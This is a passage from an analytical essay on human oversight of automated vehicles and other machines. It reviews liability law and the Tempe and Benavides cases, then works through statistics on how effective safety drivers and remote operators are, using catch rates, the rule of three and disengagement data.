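A later California law, AB 1777, took effect in July 2026. It requires manufacturers to give emergency services a way to talk to a remote operator, and to direct their cars to leave or avoid an emergency zone within two minutes of a request. When there is no driver to ticket, police can issue a notice of a traffic violation to the company. This makes the company answerable for the car's behaviour, but the law does not set a standard for how well the remote operator can see or how many cars she may handle.

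No federal rule sets standards for remote operators. In his letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) wrote that companies' standards and qualifications for these operators "vary widely", though he accepted that remote operators are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

| Law | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not mentioned | What the system can do, its limits and its output | A stop function, and authority and support from the organisation |
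| EU Machinery Regulation | Not mentioned | A complete and accurate view, and alerts to danger | Start, stop or send to a safe position |
| UK Act, user-in-charge | Long enough to prepare and take over | A demand that she can perceive | Full control once she takes over |
| German Road Traffic Act | A sufficient reserve | Data for judging a proposed manoeuvre | Approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle |
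| California's 2018 testing rules | Not mentioned | The car's location and status | Power to drive or stop the car is optional |

California's 2018 rules come closest to requiring only that a person supervise the system. None of these laws sets a response time in seconds for supervisors, and none requires a company to demonstrate with real supervisors that they can intervene in time.

### The moral crumple zone

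In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest person gets the blame, even if that person had little control over how the system behaved. Elish compared human operators to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that operators can protect the technology and its makers.

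One of Elish's cases was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They then made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. Many people blamed operator error, although the designers had given the operators a misleading light.

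"Control" can mean the ability to act in the last seconds before an accident, when the operator may be the only person who can do anything. It can also mean the power that designers and managers have, over the preceding months, to decide what she will see, how long she will have and whether anyone will back her up. Elish's claim is about the system as a whole, so it can hold even when the operator made a real mistake. But it is easy to overuse, because a supervisor who ignored a clear warning for a minute is not a crumple zone just because a company built the machine.

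A supervisor can also be blamed before any court is involved. For example, an Army board wanted to reprimand the Patriot tactical director.

### Tempe: one defendant

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death. The following year, a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

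Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, treats the case as a clear example of a crumple zone. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, while the driver became what Htin calls a "liability sponge" for the design's failures. Uber had removed the second person from each car and turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking, but only the driver got a criminal record.

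The case is still a poor example of impossible intervention, because the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Htin attributes the driver's distraction to the vigilance decrement, but that explanation fits poorly because she had started watching a television show before reaching a public road. Holding her partly responsible is reasonable.

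The case shows how much easier it is to prosecute a person than a company. A video recorded where the driver was looking, and phone records showed what was playing. To prosecute Uber, a prosecutor would have had to show that decisions made by different people over many months, each with some engineering or business reason, amounted to a crime by the company. The driver's case ended in a plea bargain, so no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's.

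Britain's new immunity would not have helped her. Her job was to monitor the road and intervene immediately, so under the 2024 Act the car would not have been travelling autonomously and she would not have been a user-in-charge. The same is true of someone using BlueCruise or Autopilot. The immunity protects people who are allowed to look away, while those with the harder job of watching constantly remain under ordinary driving law.

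### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. The policies can then do harm by making it acceptable to use a flawed system. An agency can answer any criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when the algorithm fails.

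Green wrote about government decisions such as risk scores for defendants, not about cars or robots. His argument carries over fairly well, and in one respect it is stronger for machines that move, because a judge has time to question a risk score and the operator of a moving machine may not. For example, Uber's engineers could accept a one-second suppression of braking partly because a safety driver was supposed to take over. That choice would have been much harder to justify if the car had been empty.

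One argument for naming a supervisor is that victims then have someone to hold to account. Without one, a company might say that the software made the decision and that nobody could have predicted it. This argument has some force for investigations, because a supervisor can explain what she saw and report problems before anyone gets hurt. It is much weaker for compensation, because a safety driver can't pay for a lifetime of medical care. Punishing her also doesn't change the software in the next car. The British approach of naming a responsible company for each vehicle gives victims a better defendant, even when no person could have intervened.

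Another reply is that lawmakers can make the duty substantive. The Machinery Regulation already does this in part. It specifies what the supervisor must see and does not count the supervisor as a safety function. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before they adopt it. The decision would then go to public review. He did not propose abolishing human involvement.

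This seems the right answer to his own objection, and it would be easier to apply to cars and robots than to many government systems. Engineers can measure how far a robot arm moves before a person stops it, but it is hard to measure whether a judge gave a risk score the right weight. A rule that requires only documents could recreate the problem, though, because a company can describe a supervisor's role thoroughly without finding out whether she can perform it.

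### Benavides v. Tesla: shared fault

A Florida jury reached a different result from the Tempe prosecution. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a partial automation system, in Key Largo. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

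In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury set total compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla responsible for $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

Lawyers for Benavides's family and Angulo argued that the car let drivers use Autopilot on roads where it was unsuitable, had no camera to check whether the driver was watching, and did not brake automatically for a hazard outside its lane. They also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

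Tesla has appealed. In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), several business groups argue that the verdict should be overturned. They point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. Under Florida law, a product is judged by the technology of its time, and the groups say the three missing features were not standard in 2019. They also argue that a maker does not have to warn people of obvious dangers, such as speeding through a junction while looking for a phone.

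The point about the accelerator is a serious objection to the claim that better automatic braking would have saved Benavides, because a car that brakes while the driver is pressing the accelerator creates risks of its own. The argument about the technology of the time is less convincing. General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017, with a camera that monitored the driver and software that restricted the system to mapped motorways. In the same year, after the fatal crash near Williston, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The danger was therefore known two years before the crash in Key Largo, and the jury could recognise it without hindsight.

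The punitive damages, about 82 per cent of what Tesla owes, are more vulnerable. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation, and the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. If it is the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million, well above the award. If it is only Tesla's share, the cap is $127.7 million and the court must cut the award by more than a third. The Chamber also cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, because the system was state of the art and Tesla had warned against misuse.

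The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

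Whatever happens on appeal, the verdict counts against the idea that blame always falls on the nearest person. The jurors heard evidence about the design and gave the maker a third of the fault. This was possible partly because a civil court can divide responsibility by percentages, while a criminal court must find each defendant guilty or not guilty. McGee and the Tempe driver could both have prevented their crashes by looking up, so neither case shows how a court would treat a supervisor who was watching carefully and had no time to act.

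### Moving the duty to the maker

Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed treating the driving software in that situation as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and holding the manufacturer liable for its negligence. If the car ran a red light, a victim would only have to show that a careful human driver would have stopped. Under ordinary product liability, she may need experts to find a defect in the design or the code, which can cost more than the compensation for a modest injury.

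The hard cases arise when a person and a computer share the driving, which Koopman and Widen call "the awkward middle". They want clear rules for when the person's failure to intervene counts against her. They think a company should not be able to shift liability to a driver by handing her a situation she had no realistic chance of dealing with.

Htin reaches a similar conclusion through a formula that American courts use to define negligence. Someone is negligent if:

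*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. In an invented example, a camera that watches the driver costs $50 a car, or $50 million for a million cars, and would prevent ten deaths that a court values at $10 million each. The maker is negligent if it leaves the camera out, because the $100 million of harm prevented exceeds the cost.

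The formula breaks down when applied to a supervisor with half a second to react, because no precaution she could have taken would have prevented the harm. Htin argues that courts should focus instead on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost, which will often be the developer. He would presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm, unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. The organisation using the system would have to design the supervisor's job around what people can do, and train her for failures as well as normal operation.

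The presumption is a good idea because the developer has the data. The defence that Htin would allow is more doubtful, because a developer could follow a general risk-management standard and still leave its supervisors only one second to act. Evidence that real supervisors had intervened in time would be a better defence.

The EU has adopted part of this approach. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can then try to prove otherwise.

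Makers object that such rules would turn them into insurers for every accident involving their products. In the Chamber's brief, the business groups call the Benavides verdict an "innovation tax". They argue that Tesla would have been safer in court if it had sold the car without driver assistance, and that companies will therefore withhold features that save lives. They add that juries judge old products by new standards, and that engineers and regulators should make these choices.

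This argument has some merit. If partial automation prevented a hundred deaths and caused ten, a company that had to pay for the ten and received nothing for preventing the hundred might stop selling it. But the argument assumes that the feature only adds protection. The experiments on attention suggest that it also gives drivers a reason to look away. Unlike an ordinary car, a partially automated one can drive itself well for half an hour and then fail to brake. It is fair for a company that profits from reducing the driver's work to pay for some of the harm caused by the inattention that predictably follows.

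Drivers might also become more careless if they knew that the maker would pay. This is a strong objection to a rule that always blames the maker, which the jury in Benavides did not apply. It is much weaker against a rule limited to cases where the person could not reasonably have intervened, because more care would not have helped. Drivers already have a stronger reason to watch the road than any lawsuit could give them, because their own lives are at risk.

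Some carmakers have accepted the principle. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving autonomously. He meant cars that would not need a supervisor, and carmakers have been much less willing to promise the same for cars that do.

A rule of this kind needs a test of what someone could "reasonably" have done. If a court used the mean takeover time from the experiments, it would find fault with many drivers who reacted normally. It would be fairer to use the time that nearly all attentive drivers need in the same situation. The maker would be liable if the machine gave less time than that. If it gave more, a court could divide the fault, as the Florida jury did.

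Under that test, the driver in San Antonio who could have seen the stopped Honda for about 12 seconds would bear much of the blame, and Ford might share it because its timer reset after a glance of 0.2 seconds. A driver whose car suddenly steered into a barrier half a second away would bear no blame. The maker would usually have the records needed to distinguish these cases, so it makes sense to require the maker to produce them.

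## When does supervision make a system safer, and how can that be tested?

A supervisor makes a system safer if she prevents more harm than her own mistakes cause. Waymo's safety drivers seem to have done so in 2019, when they prevented about 27 collisions and minor contacts in 6.1 million miles. Most companies that rely on supervisors publish too little for anyone to check whether those supervisors make their systems safer. A company needs about 300 trials in a row without a miss to support a claim that people catch 99 per cent of a machine's dangerous errors. In Volvo's track experiments, the driver had to act in 76 trials and crashed in 21 of them.

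### What Waymo's safety drivers prevented

Nobody can observe whether a car would have crashed if its supervisor had not stepped in, so Waymo used simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes simulations of every occasion in 2019 when a safety driver in the Phoenix area switched off the automation. Waymo ran the car's software forward from that moment to see where the car would have gone. If its path crossed another road user's, Waymo also simulated that person's reaction, because a real driver would often have braked or swerved.

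In 27 of these interventions, the simulated car came into contact with something. Another 20 contacts actually happened, including one during 65,000 miles of driving with nobody at the wheel. In two of the 20, the simulation suggested that the safety driver had softened the impact.

Safety drivers therefore prevented 27 of the 46 contacts that happened or would have happened had they not intervened, or 59 per cent. That figure understates their effect, because in 14 of the real contacts another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, and a safety driver can do little about most of those. Excluding all rear-end collisions leaves 31 events, and the driver prevented or softened the contact in 27 of them.

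Nearly all the events began with someone else's mistake, such as running a stop sign. In four of them, a car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right. In simulation, the Waymo car turned anyway, but on the road the safety driver had taken over. According to the Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove*, the safety drivers were better than the software at anticipating danger.

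Waymo built the simulation and gave each simulated road user one fixed response, although real people's reactions vary. A slightly quicker reaction could turn some of the 27 simulated contacts into near misses. The roads were also suburban, with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour. Even if only half of the 27 contacts would have happened, the drivers prevented about 13.

Later figures from San Francisco are harder to interpret. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared these crash rates:

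| Who or what was driving | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139 million | 15.5 |
| Several companies' test cars with safety drivers | 9.2 million | 15.7 |
| Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel | 1.0 million | 14.1 |
| Cruise cars with nobody at the wheel, testing | 0.5 million | 58.6 |
| Cruise cars with nobody at the wheel, paid service | 0.3 million | 63.9 |

With safety drivers aboard, the test cars crashed about as often as Uber drivers, although some of their software was probably immature. Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often. Safety drivers may have masked weaknesses in Cruise's software, but the table doesn't prove it, because Cruise's two rows contain only 44 crashes and companies had to report every driverless crash, however slight. That rule also applied to Waymo's driverless cars, so it doesn't explain the gap between the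 two companies.

### What airline pilots catch

The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, cites audits in which crews dealt with a malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights. The union has an interest in showing that airlines need pilots, and many of these faults were presumably minor. But the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which brought together US regulators, industry and researchers, found that pilots frequently reduce risks in flight and that aviation relies on them to do so. It also found that pilots sometimes trust automation too much and hesitate to intervene. Very few data sources record pilots' successful interventions, so nobody can calculate a crew's success rate from accident reports.

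Qantas Flight 72 is one example of successful human intervention. In 2008, false sensor data led the Airbus's flight computers to push the nose down, much as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Many people on board were hurt, but the pilots regained control and landed. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) compares this flight with Lion Air 610, Ethiopian 302 and two other accidents. It concludes that experienced crews made well-timed decisions and that time pressure made responses worse.

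Chandra and colleagues call their observations somewhat speculative, and we can't separate the effect of the crew's experience from that of the aircraft's design using five accidents chosen by the FAA. The Airbus was at cruising height and its false commands were brief, while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Chandra and colleagues also read 20 incident reports by pilots. Checklists worked in several of these incidents, but crews found it hard to decide when to stop diagnosing a fault and start planning to land somewhere else.

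### What the successful cases share

Waymo's safety drivers and airline pilots have training, a full set of controls and frequent practice. Schwall and colleagues report that more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements, when the automation is switched off, led to no simulated contact. Since 27 did, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles on average. Only a tiny fraction were related to safety, but all of them gave the drivers practice in taking control.

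A test driver who takes over needlessly also loses only a few seconds, and her employer may learn something, because Waymo adds these events to the scenarios on which it tests new software. She can therefore act on weak evidence, before the situation becomes an emergency. A Patriot operator who thinks a missile is coming at her has no option that does so little harm if she is wrong.

The evidence for two-person crews and short shifts is less direct. Vigilance experiments support frequent breaks, since most of the decline in detection happens within about half an hour. A second person helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 20 per cent of hazards independently, the pair misses only 4 per cent. But two people who look through the same windscreen and trust the same software tend to miss the same things. If half of each person's misses are hazards that neither could have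 noticed, the pair misses at least 10 per cent. None of the three pilots in the cockpit of Asiana Flight 214 noticed the change to HOLD.

A company can measure what a second person adds. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an experiment that compared how 18 two-pilot airline crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator with both pilots working, with one resting, and with one alone in the cockpit. On some flights, something went wrong. Robotaxi developers could run the same comparison with safety drivers.

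### Catch rate and residual risk

The catch rate is the share of dangerous machine errors that the supervisor stops in time. The harm that remains is:

residual risk = errors × (1 − catch rate) + harm from wrong interventions

Here "errors" means those that would cause a crash if nobody acted. A wrong intervention might be a startled driver swerving into the next lane, or a remote worker telling the car to proceed when it should wait.

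Suppose a car's software makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles. Its supervisor catches 95 of them. The other five cause crashes, and she causes one more by intervening wrongly, for a total of six. Engineers then reduce the software's errors to 25 over the same distance. The new total depends on how much less attentive she becomes, as shown in the table, which assumes she still causes one crash herself.

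| Catch rate with the better software | Errors missed | Total crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 6 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 13.5 |

The better software makes the whole system more dangerous once the catch rate falls below 80 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, however, the supervisor is worth having, because without her there would be 25 crashes. She stops being worth having when:

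errors × catch rate < harm from wrong interventions

If the software made only one error every two million miles, a supervisor who caught every error would prevent half a crash per million miles, but her wrong interventions would still cause one. The company should then remove her power to make hurried overrides, and perhaps give her a different job. These numbers are invented. If she intervened less often, her wrong interventions might also become rarer, or she might intervene less skillfully because she had lost practice.

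*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) also separates the chance of a failure from the chance that a failure leads to harm. In its worked example, oversight costing $100,000 a month cuts expected monthly losses from $1,275,000 to $225,000. But the two chances may not be independent. The paper suggests that at Knight Capital, a trading firm, heavy automation may have discouraged thorough testing before launch.

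A supervisor's presence can have the same effect on a car's designers, as with Uber's delayed emergency braking. To judge what a supervisor adds to safety, one should therefore compare the supervised car with the one the company would have built if it could not count on her.

Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal called synergy, in which a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Testing for it requires comparing the machine alone, the person alone and the two together.

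### Why false alarms matter

A supervisor who stopped a robot every ten seconds would catch nearly every error, but the robot would get no work done. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models this trade-off. A checker sees noisy evidence and must decide whether something is wrong, with a fixed limit on false alarms. The share of errors missed is:

miss rate = Φ(*a* − *d*)

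*d* measures how far the error stands out from the noise, in standard deviations, and *a* is the threshold set by the limit on false alarms. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. For an error with a *d* of 3, the model gives these results:

| False alarms allowed | Threshold *a* | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 normal events | 1.64 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 46% |

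The checker's eyesight and the evidence are the same in every row, so a manager who complains about needless stops can halve a supervisor's catch rate without changing either. A catch rate means little unless the company also gives the false-alarm rate from the same test.

### Planting failures

The most direct test is to plant a failure, in a simulator or on a track, and see whether the supervisor stops it in time. Volvo's experiments are a good model because the car drove almost perfectly for half an hour before an obstacle appeared. A realistic test like this yields perhaps one useful trial per person per session. Planting a failure every few minutes is cheaper, but it overstates how often supervisors intervene in time because the failures are no longer rare.

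Unannounced drills can test people at work. A robotaxi company could add recorded requests with known answers to its remote agents' queue, including some showing school buses with flashing lights, and count the wrong answers. No car would act on the answers, so nobody would be in danger. Deliberately causing a failure in a real car in traffic would be reckless unless something other than the supervisor could stop the car. Drills may also help people notice real problems, because they would see problems more often, but a company that measured its catch rate with drills would have to keep running them for that rate to apply.

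Reviews of near misses are also useful if reviewers look for hazards to which the supervisor did not respond. If they examine only her interventions, they will overlook the times when luck prevented a crash. They should measure her response time from the moment the hazard became visible, and report the slowest times along with the average. Langer and colleagues add that evaluators should check whether interventions correct the error, and compare designs for the supervisor's display.

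The machine needs to be tested separately from its supervisor, because the share of failures a supervisor catches doesn't show how much harm still occurs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A supervisor who prevented 99 per cent of those crashes would still leave the car crashing about ten times as often as a human driver, and matching the human rate would require preventing about 99.9 per cent.

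### The rule of three

Suppose a supervisor gets through *n* trials without a miss. If her true miss rate is *m*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *m* could be before a clean record became less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly:

*m* = 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

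| Catch rate claimed | Trials needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30 |
| 99% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 |

If the supervisor misses once, supporting the 99 per cent claim takes about 470 trials instead of 300. The trials also have to be independent and resemble the real job. Three hundred trials with the same ten alert people provide little evidence about how a supervisor who tends to fall asleep would perform.

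The rule also applies to crash records. In July 2026, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Dividing that mileage by three shows that the true rate could still be as high as one notable incident every 127,000 miles. Tesla estimates that a human driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles (Fortune, 2026). The record therefore doesn't show that the cars are safer than human drivers, even if "notable" covered minor collisions, which is doubtful.

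Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's Cybercab service. The count alone doesn't show how safe the service is, because eight crashes in 100,000 miles would be 100 times the rate of eight in ten million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies comparing crash rates with those of human drivers can cover only the operators that publish their mileage.

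### Why disengagement counts mislead

California requires companies testing with safety drivers to report disengagements. A falling count, which people often read as progress, can also mean that the driver has stopped paying attention, the routes are easier or the company has told her to intervene less.

The results also depend on how a disengagement is defined. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of Waymo's disengagements would have led to a contact, but Chen and Shladover cite another analysis in which 68 per cent happened in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. These studies almost certainly counted different things. Waymo included every time the automation was switched off, while California asks only for certain safety-related cases, and Chen and Shladover say its requirement is too vague to produce uniform reports.

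Cruise reported an average of one reportable disengagement every 28,520 miles in 2020 and none in the last three months of the year, according to The Robot Report. The cars' crash rate two years later was higher than one would expect if these figures meant that they no longer needed people. Cruise and Waymo had both said that disengagement reports were misleading.

Publishing no intervention figures is worse, though, because crash counts alone don't show how safe the cars would be without monitors. Fortune counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles of Tesla's Austin service up to mid-January 2026, nearly all of them with a safety monitor aboard. TechSpot noted in an earlier report that Tesla had not released figures on how often the monitors intervened. Ignoring crashes that no monitor could have prevented, the same 14 crashes could result from 28 dangerous errors, if monitors caught half,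 or from 1,400, if they caught 99 per cent. Without monitors, the software would crash about every 29,000 miles in the first case and every 570 in the second. A regulator deciding whether Tesla may remove its monitors would need to know which case is closer to the truth.

Regulators could ask companies to sort disengagements by what would have happened without them, as Waymo did, and to report their method, the mileage and the crashes that supervisors failed to prevent.

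### Koopman's steps for remote help

Remote help works only if all five of Koopman's steps succeed. They begin with the machine detecting a problem and reducing the danger, and end with a person who has the authority to act. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five work about 95 per cent of the time. That would be far too low if every failure caused a crash, but a lost connection or a busy assistant only causes delay when the car has already stopped somewhere safe. A misunderstanding is more dangerous because a wrong answer can make the car drive on when it was right to stop, as with the school bus in Austin.

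The first step matters most, and it is hard. Koopman defines an edge case as something the machine's training left out, even if it may seem ordinary to a person. His examples include people dressed in yellow and a pedestrian who is standing but moving at 20 miles an hour, as someone on a scooter might be. A car that mistakes such a person for something else may never send a request for help.

Koopman writes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that a robotaxi may give up on a situation as long as it doesn't create an unreasonable risk by doing so. Cruise's car failed at this when it pulled over with a woman underneath. Koopman also wants robotaxis to stay safe during a complete communications blackout. Military drones offer a precedent, since some have a contingency plan to fly to a safe area without an operator, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings told Axios.

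### Designs that do not wait for a person

A machine that brakes for an obstacle, slows down when its uncertainty is high or reaches a minimal risk condition by itself can prevent harm even if its supervisor is asleep. Slowing down is especially effective because, with hard braking, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour but only about 5 metres from 30.

The best evidence that cars can drive safely without timely human intervention comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. This is the company's own analysis, but the mileage is large and the result is consistent with earlier findings. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a study of the first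 7.1 million miles that found an 80 per cent reduction in crashes with injuries. Remote agents still responded to requests from the cars, so these results are for a system that needs human help, though rarely within seconds.

A good average safety record can hide a bad one in rare situations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke the rules around school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He adds that if the fault was new, the earlier safe miles were driven by different software and had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses. The overall reduction in injuries still matters more to most road users, but a company can't use it to excuse a specific, known danger to children, especially when it could keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day.

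Caution can also create hazards. During the San Francisco blackout, cars that stopped to wait for answers blocked emergency vehicles. A driver who expects a cautious car to keep going may also hit it from behind. In one of the rear-end collisions in Waymo's 2019 data, the Waymo car had braked almost to a halt in the middle of a left turn. Human drivers are often hit from behind too, so these crashes alone do not show that Waymo's cars brake too readily.

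Automatic braking can also outperform a supervisor in an emergency. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes simulations in which researchers made a partial automation system misjudge the road. Automatic emergency braking prevented up to 100 per cent of forward collisions. A simulated driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds prevented 40 to 69 per cent of accidents, depending on the fault.

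The simulated driver and automatic braking did not always work well together. In tests that combined several kinds of fault, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents, but the driver with automatic braking prevented only about 51 per cent. A real driver might have adapted, and the result may be peculiar to this software. Still, a company that adds automatic braking to a supervised car should repeat its planted-failure tests with the supervisor and the brakes working together.
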